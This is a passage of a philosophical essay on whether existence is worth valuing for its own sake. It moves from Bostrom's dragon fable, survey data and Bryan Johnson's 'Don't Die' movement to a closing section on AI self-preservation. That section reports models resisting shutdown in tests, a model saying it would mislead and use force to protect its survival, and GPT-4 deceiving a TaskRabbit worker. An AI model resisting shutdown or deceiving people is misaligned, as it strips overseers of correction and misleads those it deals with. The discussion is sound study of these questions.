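Her advice wouldn't move a pure survivor in the same way. He values a year of wandering in animal skins as much as a year at home with his family, so his only objection to the search would be the added danger from the lions and from the deadly water he has to cross to reach Uta-napishti.

### Bostrom's dragon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks people make the opposite mistake and accept death too easily. In his story *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a dragon demands thousands of people to eat every day, and a king builds a railway to deliver them. For centuries nobody can hurt the dragon, and respected people explain that it is part of the natural order. Then scientists realise they could build a missile to kill it. At a public meeting, an adviser praises the shortness of life, and then a small boy shouts that the dragon is bad and that he wants his grandmother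 back. Years later the missile kills the dragon, but too late to save one last trainload of people, and the king regrets not starting sooner.

The dragon in Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" stands for ageing. Its victims are old but as vigorous and healthy as the young, unlike Tithonus, whom Zeus made immortal but left to decay. Hardly any reader will side with the dragon when its victims have healthy life to lose. Bostrom says in his commentary that he wants to extend healthy life and that extra years of sickness would be pointless, which is consistent with the hymn's warning about Tithonus.

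"The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" is a good reply to people who accept death because it is natural, or because everyone has always died. We wouldn't accept those reasons from someone who was loading his neighbours onto the train to the dragon. But the story doesn't answer Williams's argument that an endless life would become tedious, because it ends soon after the dragon dies, and Elina's troubles begin much later. Readers are also angry with the dragon partly because it is a tyrant that eats people, whereas nobody is to blame for ageing. The story gives little support to valuing mere existence, since the boy misses his grandmother's company and would hardly be satisfied to learn that the dragon was keeping her alive in a cave.

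### What a story can establish

A year before Čapek's play, George Bernard Shaw published *Back to Methuselah* (1921), in which people who live for three hundred years become wise enough to govern themselves properly. Čapek's Elina also lives for three hundred years, but she becomes cold and bored. Neither writer had a real case to draw on, so their stories can't settle which result is more likely. Writers also need something to go wrong, and a play about nine hundred contented years would be dull. The shortage of such plays is no evidence that such a life would be bad.

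Pollen says that Williams can be accused of drawing general conclusions about human psychology from a single thought experiment. This is a little unfair, because Williams uses Elina to illustrate an argument about character that he thinks applies to everyone. But that argument depends on the claim that every character's interests run out, and readers may find this claim convincing because they have Elina in mind. If Shaw's wise statesmen were the usual example, the claim might seem much less obvious.

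Philosophers who try to imagine endless life don't agree either. Greene quotes Nagel, who can't imagine ever growing tired of life and wonders whether Williams is just more easily bored. Larry Temkin admits that his own views are speculative and advises readers to be very skeptical of them. Burley (2009), in *Immortality and Meaning*, concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, argues only that an immortal life can be desirable, which is a safer claim than that it would be.

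Stories are more reliable when they show that a wish is badly worded. The dawn goddess asked for immortality and got exactly that, and we can see what she left out without knowing anything about the psychology of immortals. A story can also help a reader find out what she wants. If she would turn down Elina's next three hundred years, she doesn't put existence above everything else. But that is her answer as she is now, and it might be different if Elina were still learning new songs.

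## How people weigh survival: surveys, patients and the Don't Die movement

Pollsters and health researchers ask large numbers of people questions similar to whether they would take Elina's elixir in Čapek's play. Most of these people have no theory about the value of life. Their answers give some idea of how people weigh the length of a life against what it contains, but little idea of how good a very long life would be.

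### How long Americans said they wanted to live

Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) reports a telephone survey of 2,012 U.S. adults conducted that spring. Before mentioning any new treatment, interviewers asked people how long they would like to live. The median answer was 90 years, about 11 more than U.S. life expectancy at the time. Most people (69%) named an age between 79 and 100, 14% named 78 or less, and only 4% wanted to live past 120.

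Very few of these people seem to have had their own existence as an ultimate end, since someone who did would have no reason to stop at 90. But many of them may have named an age they thought they could reach, or pictured the frailest person they knew and chosen a lower number. Their own age also seems to have mattered. Among younger adults, 19% wanted to live no more than 78 years, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over, who were already near or past that age. Someone who says at 25 that 78 years is enough may want another year at 78, just as Nagel expected always to want another week.

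The interviewers also asked about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Only 38% said they would want them and 56% said they would not, yet 68% thought most other people would. People may underestimate how many others share their reluctance, or some may have been embarrassed to admit they would like to live that long. More than half had heard nothing about such treatments before the call, so their answers were first reactions.

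People who refuse the treatments may still want to live longer. Two-thirds expected scientists to offer the treatments before fully understanding their effects on health, which would give a cautious person who cared only about survival a good reason to refuse. Two-thirds also thought that longer lives would strain natural resources, and 51% said the treatments would be bad for society. Of those who thought the treatments would be bad for society, 83% didn't want them for themselves. They may have been putting other people first, or they may have already disliked the idea and used the harm to society to justify their dislike. About 13% of the same group wanted the treatments anyway, which comes to about 7% of everyone surveyed. They come closest to putting their own survival first, though people can want something for themselves while thinking that its widespread use is bad for society.

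Pew Research Center found that people who believe in an afterlife were about as likely to want the treatments (39%) as people who don't (37%).

The question about living to 120 didn't specify how healthy the extra years would be. Some people who declined may have imagined decades of vigorous middle age, like Elina's, and others decades of frailty in a nursing home, closer to Tithonus's fate. To find out which, an interviewer would have to offer each person the years twice, once with good health guaranteed and once without. Accepting only the healthy years would show that a person cares what her life contains, while refusing both offers would show that she has some objection besides frailty.

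### Trading years for health

Health economists ask more exactly, using the time trade-off method. An interviewer describes a state of health, such as being in constant pain and needing help to wash, and asks someone to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then offers her a shorter life in full health, and varies its length until she finds the two equally good. If that happens at four years, the state gets a value of 4/10, or 0.4, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

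Some health states score below zero because people say they would rather die at once than spend ten years in them. To measure how far below zero a state falls, the interviewer can add ten healthy years at the start. People then choose between ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state, and some number of healthy years followed by death. If someone finds the two options equally good when that number is seven, they would give up three healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state has a value of (7 − 10)/10, or −0.3.

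A pure survivor would refuse all of these trades, even ten years of agony for nine years and 364 days of perfect health, so it would give every state a value of 1. A person who loved good health but gave survival absolute priority would answer the same way. The woman who values a state at 0.4 would give up six years of existence to be well for the other four, so if she means it, existence is not her highest end.

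A high score is harder to interpret. Suppose a father wants to see his nine-year-old daughter turn eighteen. He might refuse any offer of less than nine years, however bad the state was, and so give it a value of 0.9, but he would be enduring it for his daughter's sake. A score above zero also doesn't show that existence itself has value, since someone in constant pain can still enjoy talking to her friends.

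Seriously ill hospital patients have told researchers that some conditions would be worse than death, including depending on a breathing machine and losing control of their bladder and bowels. These patients have more reason than most people to think carefully about the question, so their answers are good evidence against the claim that everybody would choose life on any terms, as Maecenas says he would. Nagel can accept their answers because he allows that enough particular evils may outweigh the value of experience.

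But a patient who has never been on a breathing machine has to imagine it, and people who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. They may have adapted, or found that they can still enjoy more than they had feared. The time trade-off method also assumes that each year in a state of health counts the same. A man might be able to bear a month of constant nausea but not ten years of it, so the value he gives to ten years would be a poor guide to how he values a month.

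Even an honest and well-informed answer shows only what someone prefers. If 56% of people would turn down the chance to live to 120 and 38% would take it, it doesn't follow that either group is mistaken. We can sometimes show that a preference depends on a false belief. A woman who refuses the treatment because she expects forty years of decay may change her mind when she hears that she would stay healthy. If she still refuses, the survey can't settle whether she should, and we have to return to the arguments of Williams, Frankfurt and Nagel.

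### Existence as the highest virtue

Few people say outright that existence comes first, but the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson does. He sold his online payments company in 2013 and now spends about $2 million a year trying to slow or reverse his ageing. His movement is named after his slogan, "Don't Die". According to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2025), he plans to make it a religion, with opening rituals and sessions where people apologise to their bodies for having harmed them. He also has a commercial interest in the idea. Mills (2026), in *Inside Bryan Johnson's quest to make 300 the new 70*, reports that one of Johnson's companies sells supplements and olive oil, and another sells personal longevity care for between $75,000 and $1 million a year.

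Bryan Johnson states his view most fully in a podcast interview, Bankless' *Bryan Johnson* (2025). He describes Don't Die as a new moral philosophy in which "existence itself is the highest virtue", ahead of profit, status and power. He seems to mean that existence is the highest value, since it is odd to call existence a virtue when cruel people exist as well as kind ones.

He argues that people now rank things the other way round. Some of his friends who trade cryptocurrency wake up every couple of hours to check prices, and he says they are trading their lives for money. He concludes that society values power, status and wealth more than existence. But someone who shortens their life by a year to get rich has shown at most that they value the money more than that year. A woman who drives to a concert accepts a tiny risk of being killed on the way, and nobody would say she values music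 more than her life.

In a podcast excerpt reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Bryan Johnson on human values*, Johnson adds that people make these trades because they know they will die anyway. He has a point, because a longer future gives a person more to lose, but that is a reason to be careful whatever she wants to do with that time.

Johnson also says that not dying right now is the one thing every human being wants. As evidence, he cites the first month of the Covid pandemic, when people around the world cancelled their plans. They did give up a great deal that month, but many were trying to protect their parents as well as themselves.

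The claim is too strong in any case, because some people do want to die. Johnson told the comedian Theo Von that he was depressed for ten years and thought of ending his life, and that only his children stopped him, according to Infobae's *Bryan Johnson revoluciona el envejecimiento con inteligencia artificial* (2026). Concern for other people kept him going, as Williams would have expected.

Even if nearly everyone wants not to die today, that doesn't make existence the highest value, because people can want something very much and want other things more. It also doesn't show that they want to live for centuries. Presumably almost everyone Pew interviewed hoped to be alive the next morning, yet most said they would not want to live to 120.

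### Four principles

Johnson sums up Don't Die in four rules. Thompson Payton (2023), in *Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again*, gives an early version. The first rule is not to die, and the others are not to kill one another, not to destroy the planet and not to underestimate the importance of aligning with AI. Johnson told his audience that these rules were humanity's whole to-do list and that "Nothing else matters". By the time of the Bankless interview, the fourth rule had changed to aligning AI with Don't Die.

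The first two rules can conflict. Anna and Ben, the castaways with ten rations, can't both follow "Don't die" for long, and one of them may be able to follow it only by killing the other. When one of the hosts asks whether the highest virtue is the individual's existence or humanity's, Johnson says it is a combination of both, but he doesn't say what to do when the two conflict. If the individual's existence comes first, Anna is permitted to kill Ben. If the goal is for as many people as possible to go on existing, a lone sailor should want the rescue vessel to leave him and save the other five, even though he would be breaking the first rule to serve the principle behind it.

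Johnson says AI is the only reason he is doing this. He expects people to create a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, and thinks they should set it an example by refusing to kill themselves or each other for gain. He also argues that Homo erectus, a human ancestor, could not have predicted microscopes or antibiotics a million years ago, and that we may be just as unable to imagine what AI will bring. He concludes that the only intelligent thing we can say about the future is that we don't want to die yet.

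This is a sensible argument for caution, but it treats survival as a means. If we don't know what will turn out to be worth having, we should try to be around when we find out. Someone who already knew that existence was the highest value would not need to wait and see. (Whether an AI should also want to preserve itself is a separate question, which the fourth rule leaves open.)

### Whether Don't Die is selfish

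Ryan, one of the Bankless hosts, says he is happy for humanity to survive but feels there is something greedy about trying to live for ever himself. Johnson first suggests the feeling is a habit. People learn to return compliments and make sacrifices for others, and these rules come to feel true, although they are not true in the way physics is.

They may learn them, but explaining where a feeling comes from doesn't show that it is mistaken, and the same kind of explanation applies to Johnson's view. He relies on our instinctive wish not to die, which we presumably have because our ancestors needed it, and that wish isn't true in the way physics is either.

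His main answer is that Don't Die is for everyone. He denies that it is a pursuit of individual immortality. He says no one person can defeat ageing, so it is "probably the biggest team sport". In the interview that Infobae reports, he also speaks of people cooperating to preserve their existence, even if only for one more day.

A pure survivor could agree with all of this. Anna needs Ben to hold the other end of the fishing net, and Johnson needs scientists, doctors and people willing to test treatments. If Johnson helps others only because he can't survive alone, he is still open to the charge of selfishness, since he would have no reason to help anyone who was no use to him. The better answer is that other people's lives matter to him for their own sake. His friend Lincoln Cannon, who disagrees with him about a good deal, describes him as generous with his money and time. But a person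 who values others' lives in this way may have to choose between their lives and his own, and "don't die" is no longer enough to decide which to put first.

Ryan feels better about the idea when he can phrase it as "you don't die or we don't die together". The seventy-year-old woman going into the burning house might say the same. When Ryan worries that old people would never make way for the young, Johnson says that term limits and wealth taxes could deal with this, and calls it one of the easier problems. Ryan replies that it seems like the hardest one, and his co-host adds that such problems cause wars.

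### Tomorrow's plans

At the start of the Bankless interview, a host asks Johnson why he doesn't want to die. "I want to live for tomorrow," he says. It is Wednesday, and he has "some cool things going on" on Thursday and Friday and fun plans for the weekend. He says people who expect to be bored by living for ever forget that everyone only ever lives for tomorrow, and that tomorrow always turns out to have something interesting in it.

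This may be a good reply to Williams's claim that endless life would become tedious. But it is a strange one if Johnson thinks existence is the highest value, because it gives his plans as the reason for wanting to exist. Someone who wanted above all to go on existing would want to be alive on Thursday even if the day were going to be dull. Johnson might say that he was only making conversation, and that he would want to live even if he had no plans. But people who say they simply want to live often mention pleasures and projects when asked why, and Johnson does so in his first answer.

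Later he compares existence to battery life. He says a superintelligent being would first try to prevent anything that might end its existence, and would then ask, "now, what can I do with my existence?" He likewise argues that not dying comes before solving the political problems that long lives might cause, because only people who are alive have the luxury of solving anything else.

Here survival comes first in order, but that doesn't make it the ultimate goal. A woman going abroad sorts out her passport first without valuing it more than the trip. Someone who asks "what can I do with my existence?" seems to treat existence as a means to something else.

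It is also hard to see when anyone could get to that question. Nobody's existence is ever completely secure, and Johnson agrees with Ryan that, on Johnson's view, humanity's purpose is to fight entropy, the tendency of things to fall apart, for as long as it can. If all other ends have to wait until the fight is won, they will wait forever, and an agent who loves music will never get to play its records. If they don't have to wait, then at some point a person is safe enough to accept a little extra danger for something he enjoys. Johnson seems to accept such risks. Mills reports that at forty-nine Johnson is trying to dunk a basketball, which is good exercise and good publicity but not the safest way to spend his time.

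He does sometimes rank existence more firmly. In a 2025 interview with Wired, quoted by Christianity Today, he says people may go on playing games of power in future, but on the condition that existence is the highest virtue. This puts existence first, as a limit on everything else, so people could compete for status as long as they didn't risk lives to get it. But his remarks about Thursday's plans and battery life support only the weaker claim that we have to stay alive to do other things, which hardly anyone denies.

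Johnson comes closest to defending mere existence in a thought experiment, when he asks the Bankless hosts to imagine an existence with "nowhere to go, nothing to do, no one to become". Ryan says this doesn't feel like existence, and his co-host says it feels like jail. Johnson is pleased, because he thinks nothing could offend our ideas about existence more. He then asks whether they are open-minded enough to try it for a month and see how they feel.

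If existence were the highest value, a life like this would lack nothing of great importance, and the hosts' dislike of it might be only habit. A month's trial is a reasonable way to find out whether they would get used to it, but people who enjoyed the month would have learned that they liked the quiet, which is a fact about how their lives felt. To test whether existence matters most, we would have to ask those who hated every day whether they would choose another thousand years of it.

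### Cannon's objections

In a January 2025 interview with The Free Press, Johnson calls Don't Die the oldest and most-played game in human history. Lincoln Cannon's *Don't Die Can Be Good But Thriving Is Always Better* (2025) replies to the same claim, which Johnson also made in an email. Cannon has known Johnson for a long time and helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members combine Mormon belief with hopes of using technology to go beyond human limits.

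Cannon grants that surviving to some extent is at least a necessary means to every goal, but he denies that this always requires avoiding death. People who teach their children, make works of art or build organisations go on achieving some of their goals after they die, and a soldier may die to achieve one. If "Don't Die" means that nobody should die bodily, it is not a game everyone plays. If it means that something of us should last, Cannon thinks it needs a less confusing name.

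Cannon also argues that some things are worse than death. His father died of his third cancer at forty-seven, his body wasted by the disease and the treatments, and Cannon thinks death was better for him than more of the same suffering. Technology could make suffering worse, as in the science fiction story *Altered Carbon*, where torturers kill their victims and revive them to torture them again. Johnson says we can't imagine how good existence might become, and Cannon replies that we can't imagine how bad it might become either.

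Cannon thinks people should aim at thriving instead. Surviving keeps us in the game, he says, but "all of the points come from thriving". He defines thriving as achieving one's final goals, whatever they are, which makes it everyone's aim by definition. A pure survivor, who wants only to go on existing, therefore thrives by doing so, and Cannon's definition gives her no reason to want anything else. He says survival is rarely if ever a final goal. That may be true of most people, but the claim needs evidence of the kind that surveys and the time trade-off method can provide.

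His point about suffering is much harder for Johnson to answer. Johnson could say that suffering, unlike death, may end. Suppose a sick woman expects three terrible years, each as bad as a good year is good, followed by some chance of a cure that would give her twenty good years. On these figures, holding on is worth it if the chance is better than 15%. Someone who expects medicine to advance quickly, as Johnson does, will think many patients should hold on when they would once have given up.

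But if this reply is right, she should live for the twenty good years, like the Rhodian who put up with his cage because he might get out. The reply also gives her no reason to go on if the chance is only 5%, and it would not have helped Cannon's father.

Johnson's own website gives a better reply, that the movement is fighting for people's freedom to exist for as long as they choose, according to Vesti.bg's *Биохакерът Брайън Джонсън*, a Bulgarian report of an interview he gave in October 2026. This answers both of Cannon's examples: a man dying in agony may choose to stop living, and nobody in *Altered Carbon* chose to come back for more torture. It also fits Johnson's complaint that society kills people for profit, because most people who die of bad food or overwork have not chosen to die. But it makes the freedom to decide, rather than existence, the highest value, so a person who decides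 that ninety years are enough has done nothing wrong.

### What Johnson said in 2026

In the autumn of 2025, Johnson sat next to Ezekiel Emanuel, a health policy adviser in the Obama administration, at a dinner in Colorado. Emanuel has said he would be content to live to 75. In a New York Times article, reprinted in The Business Times as *He said he was the world’s healthiest man*, Emanuel recalls that when he asked Johnson why he wanted to live to 150, Johnson said nothing.

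When the reporter asked him again in 2026, Johnson said he didn't think anyone needed a reason, because "life itself doesn't need to be qualified". He said much the same in the interview that the Bulgarian site reports. Cleave (2026), in *‘Biohacker’ Bryan Johnson*, quotes him asking, "Why do I need to defend that life is good?"

This is closer to valuing existence for its own sake than his answer about Thursday's plans. It also answers Cannon's claim that survival is only a means, since a final end needs no further reason. Frankfurt would have sided with Johnson and thought Emanuel's question irrelevant. But Frankfurt also held that a person can have a better reason to do something else. Johnson may not need to defend the claim that life is good, but he still needs to argue that it is better than everything that might compete with it. Emanuel, who thinks the point of life is to make the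 world better for one's family, community and humanity, could agree that life is good and still rank it below that goal.

In the summer of 2026, Johnson announced that he had autoimmune gastritis, in which the body attacks cells in the stomach. He denied that his regimen had caused it. He also posted that he wondered whether he had taken "this whole longevity thing too far", but he says in an article reprinted by The Business Times that he was making fun of himself. In *What could Bryan Johnson teach us about dying?*, Agar suggests that Johnson might now turn to the philosophy of mortality, and mentions Andrew Carnegie, who accepted that he would die and thought a rich man should give his money away before his death. That may be good advice, but Carnegie's reason for giving was that great fortunes should benefit society, and this would apply equally to a man who expected to live for ever.

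Johnson's diagnosis doesn't count against his view of what matters, because a person can value existence above everything else and still fall ill. His plans are better evidence of what he values. According to Vesti.bg, he is making a digital copy of his thoughts and experiences to leave to his children, his girlfriend and his followers in case he dies. He might hope that the copy would be him, but leaving it to other people suggests that he means it as a gift. When asked whether the future of AI frightens him, he says that it doesn't and that he enjoys surprises more than anything else in life.

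When Mills asked in October 2026 about his ultimate goal, he said it was to be thanked by people in the 25th century, not to exist: "Will they give me a head nod? That's the goal." He might like to be there to see it, but he could achieve that goal even if he died next year.

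## Whether an artificial agent should want to continue existing

Johnson's fourth rule left open whether an AI system should want to preserve itself. A system might want to continue existing because it has work to finish, as a writer might look after his health until his book is done. It might also want to continue existing for its own sake. Whether it has a good reason to continue existing is a separate question. People who talk about a machine's "survival instinct" often combine these three ideas. But a system could try hard to preserve itself without valuing its existence for its own sake, and it could care a great deal about existing without having a good reason to continue.

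### Staying on to finish the job

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any system that pursues a goal efficiently will try to avoid shutdown. As Chin (2026) explains in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Omohundro reasoned from economics and made no claims about how machines feel. He concluded that a rational system will tend to make itself more efficient, protect its goal from changes, gather resources and keep itself running, even if nobody programmed it to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarized the argument for self-preservation as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Similarly, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stop people turning it off mid-game.

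In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, including survival. He also thinks that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. It could place no value on its own existence and still have a reason to protect it, because it will usually count more sand if it still exists next year. Bostrom avoids calling this a drive, pointing out that most people have good reasons to fill in their tax returns but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

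The argument gives an agent a reason to continue existing only while its presence helps achieve its goal. Suppose a robot wants Maria to have a cup of coffee, and has a 95% chance of bringing it if it stays on. If nobody else can bring the coffee, shutting the robot down would lower Maria's chance of getting it by 95 percentage points. If a second robot would take over and succeed 90% of the time, shutdown would lower her chance by only five points. If the second robot would succeed 99% of the time, the first should let it take over. Once Maria has her coffee, the first robot has no further reason to exist, unless she might spill it and need another. An agent whose ultimate goal was to continue existing would want to stay on in all of these cases.

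Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that reasoning like Bostrom's needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The two robots show why this matters, because staying on promotes the goal of getting Maria her coffee if nobody else would bring it, but hinders that goal if the better robot would.

Survival can also be useful without being worth the effort of securing it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values his time more. Similarly, if a robot fetching Maria's coffee stopped to barricade the kitchen against engineers, the coffee would probably be cold by the time it reached her.

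### Gallow's random desires

Bostrom's thesis covers "a wide range" of goals, and Gallow tries to find out how wide. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about what she wants. Each act A that she could choose leads to various outcomes W with probabilities P_A(W). Her desires give each outcome a number D(W), and she chooses the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of P_A(W) × D(W) over all the outcomes. Gallow then draws the numbers at random, on these assumptions:

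- On average, we expect Sia to like every outcome equally.
- She is as likely to like an outcome more than average as to like it less by the same amount.
- Learning how much she likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much she likes any other.

It follows that if two acts have different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. For every set of desires that makes staying on better, an equally likely opposite set makes shutdown better by the same amount. If all Sia can do is fetch coffee, she would rather stay on if she wants Maria to have some, and would rather be switched off if she wants Maria to go without. So if we know only that Sia is rational, the odds that she will choose to survive are no more than even.

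Sia can usually do more than fetch coffee. If she can also hide it, both versions of her have a reason to stay on. Gallow finds a bias of this sort, towards choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets Sia choose later among three others. Her favourite of the four is three times as likely to be one she can reach by staying on as the one that follows shutdown, so she has a 75% probability of staying on.

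This bias towards more choices looks like what Bostrom predicted, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival, although the two may coincide in a particular decision. For example, Sia might have more choices with a large budget and a fixed shutdown date than with a longer life and no money.

Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, which can make Sia less likely to stay on. Suppose each of her three later options could lead to any of four different outcomes with equal probability, and we draw her desires from a bell curve. Her chance of choosing to stay on then falls from 75% to about 65%. With a hundred outcomes for each option, it falls to about 53%. An average of many random numbers is rarely very high, so a gamble over many outcomes is seldom her favourite. In a comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in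 a given decision about seeking power.

The least realistic assumption is that how much Sia likes one outcome is unrelated to how much it likes another. An agent that wants paperclips will like a world with a million and one of them about as much as a world with a million. Developers also train systems to do particular jobs rather than giving them goals at random. Most of these jobs take time, and a system can't do them while it is off. Gallow knows that training might make some desires more likely than others, but he sets this aside because he wants to test what follows from rationality when we know nothing about the agent's desires. His result is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence by itself makes a machine protect its life, but we can learn much less from it about a system that a company has trained to run a warehouse.

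### How survival could become the goal itself

A designer could build an agent whose ultimate end was to keep itself running. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why someone might deliberately release a self-preserving AI system. An operator might not understand the danger, or might think the expected profit or harm to an enemy was worth the risk. Some people would also like to see superintelligent machines replace humanity. A company that built such a system for profit would value the system's survival only as a means, while the system would value it for its own sake. The company would also have to define survival, or its system might accept the extreme gambles that come with maximising expected years.

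Survival could also become a goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system may learn a goal that makes it behave well in training and badly afterwards. Suppose a factory scraps every cleaning robot that leaves dirt behind. One robot might learn to value clean floors, while another might learn to value its own survival and clean to avoid being scrapped. Nobody could tell them apart until the factory announced that it would scrap all the robots, however well they cleaned.

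Russell thinks AI systems are more likely to get the goal from us. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports a talk in which he said that researchers spent decades trying to build machines that chose actions likely to serve the machines' own interests. Around 2020, they began training systems to imitate people, using vast amounts of human writing and speech. The people who produced it wanted to stay alive, get rich, find a spouse and gain power, and Russell expects systems that imitate them to have the same objectives.

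If he is right, survival would probably be one final end among many. People write about dying for their children as well as about clinging to life, and a system that read the *Crito* would learn Socrates' reasons for staying in prison along with Crito's for escaping. Most of the people it imitated would rank something above their own existence, so copying them is a poor way to make an agent that ranks nothing above it. A writer can also express a desire convincingly without having it, as a novelist may when writing a coward's dialogue, and a system that has learned to predict what frightened people write might be doing something similar.

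The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues from selection that the first thing practically any entity learns is how to survive. Digi24's Romanian report *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* describes an objection by Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, from a 2026 article for The Conversation. Natural selection favours traits that help rabbits survive, but it doesn't instruct any individual rabbit to stay alive, and the same would be true of machines. Companies also do most of the selecting at the moment. They keep the systems that customers find useful and retire the others, and they might keep a system because it was easy to switch off.

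Bengio and colleagues would rather avoid the problem by building a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. If that works, a machine could be very intelligent without wanting to continue or stop existing.

### What models say about wanting to survive

We might try asking an AI system whether it wants to survive. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examines how training affects the answers. It describes a language model trained on human feedback only to be helpful. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival that others might want to take, the model said it would keep the thing secret, use force if necessary, and mislead people.

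The question's hypothetical premise, that the model had a survival to protect, encouraged this answer. The model could explain how to protect its survival without wanting to survive.

The researchers then tried to discourage such statements without asking people to judge each answer. Their method went roughly like this:

1. A language model wrote questions about five traits, including a stated desire for self-preservation and a stated desire to copy itself.
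2. The helpful model wrote two answers to each question.
3. Another model chose the better answer in light of a written principle, which the researchers drew at random from four for each trait.
4. From these choices, the researchers trained a further model to give good answers higher scores.

The scoring model was tested on nine sets of 1,000 questions, on topics such as the desire to survive and the desire not to be shut down. Each question had a risky answer and a harmless one. The model was significantly better at favouring the harmless answers than models trained to score for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

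In another version, they replaced the separate principles with a single one, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and used the resulting scores to train an assistant with 175 billion parameters. The assistant was significantly less likely to express a desire for power or survival, even though they had given it no rule about either.

Researchers could make a model much more or less likely to say that it wanted to survive by changing which answers they rewarded. Kundu and colleagues say they don't assume these systems have desires. They care about the statements partly because other software might one day act on them. The training may have removed a wish to survive, or it may only have stopped the model from expressing one. The original model may also never have had such a wish. What a system says about its survival is therefore weak evidence of whether it wants to survive, at least when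 its developers have trained it on that subject.

### Why behaviour seldom settles the matter

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 turns on the astronauts who plan to disconnect it. HAL might want to live, or it might only want to complete the mission, which it believes the astronauts are putting at risk. In controlled tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, sometimes even after researchers told them to allow it. Russell concludes that AI systems have a "very strong self-preservation instinct". Chin concludes that the behaviour comes from the goals, information and tools that researchers gave the systems, not from an inner will to survive.

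The behaviour in these tests doesn't show who is right. To tell the explanations apart, we would have to change the situation so that they predicted different things:

| Situation | Wants to survive as a means | Wants to survive for its own sake | Imitates a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job is unfinished | Resists if this helps the job | Resists | Does what that person would do |
| The job is finished | Has no reason to resist | Resists | Does what that person would do |
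| A better system will take over the job | Should give way | Resists | Does what that person would do |

Even these tests could mislead us. An agent that wanted only to exist might accept being shut down if it expected engineers to delete any system that resisted, and hope they would switch it on again later. A system that wanted to finish a job might resist shutdown even after finishing because it thought someone could undo its work. A system that imitates people might act brave in one conversation and frightened in the next, depending on how each began.

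*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) puts language models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, in charge of agents on a grid. An agent uses one unit of energy each turn if it stays where it is and two if it moves, and it dies when its energy reaches zero. It can see energy sources and other agents within a square five cells wide and exchange messages within a square seven cells wide. The agents get only a description of their surroundings and of the actions they can take. Nobody tells them to survive, so if they try to, the usual explanation that they were following an instruction to survive doesn't apply.

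An agent that collects energy in this world has no assigned job, so it isn't staying alive to finish one. Its instructions don't mention survival either, but the model learned from text that presumably includes many stories and games where characters who run out of food look for more. If the agent walks towards the food, it may want to exist, or it may be continuing a familiar story.

Reproduction takes 150 units in this simulation, which would make it a more revealing choice. An agent with 200 units could sit still for 200 turns, but if it reproduces, it has enough left for only 50. An agent that cared only about how long it survived would reproduce only if the offspring helped it find food, whereas one that counted its offspring as part of itself might do so anyway. So if an agent reproduced when food was scarce, we would have some reason to doubt that its own survival came first, though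 it might just be imitating a parent.

Before we try to explain a system's behaviour, we also need to know what researchers told it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. An essay with the same title in Nautilus discusses a story Harari has told television audiences, in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle and lied to him about having poor eyesight. According to the essay, the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, provided a TaskRabbit account and a credit card, and told it to call itself Mary Brown. GPT-4 did make up the poor eyesight, but the internet is full of complaints about how hard these puzzles are for people who can't see well, so this was a likely thing for Mary Brown to say. The worker was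 still deceived, and a system imitating a frightened person could likewise do real damage, but the imitation wouldn't be evidence that the system wanted to survive for its own sake.

### What would have to continue

An AI system that wanted to continue existing would also need some idea of what it was. Suppose a man talks to a language model every evening about his garden. Each conversation ends when he closes the window. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds, remain on the company's computers, where they may be in use in thousands of other conversations. The patient character he has come to like might reappear in next year's model, which has different weights, or disappear tomorrow from the same weights if someone instructs the model to play a different character.

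If the agent is the conversation, it survives only as long as the conversation continues. If it is the weights, it survives as long as a copy is stored somewhere, even if the copy isn't running. This resembles Nagel's example of a twenty-year coma, except that someone could run the weights again at any time. If the agent is the character, it could survive the deletion of its weights as long as engineers trained a new model to have the same character. Running two copies at once would raise Parfit's puzzle about division, and an AI company can do this far more easily than a surgeon can divide a brain.

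Language models have not answered this very consistently. A helpful model told Anthropic's researchers how it would guard something vital to its survival, but a model of the same type, when asked a different question, said it had no concrete self in the way humans do.

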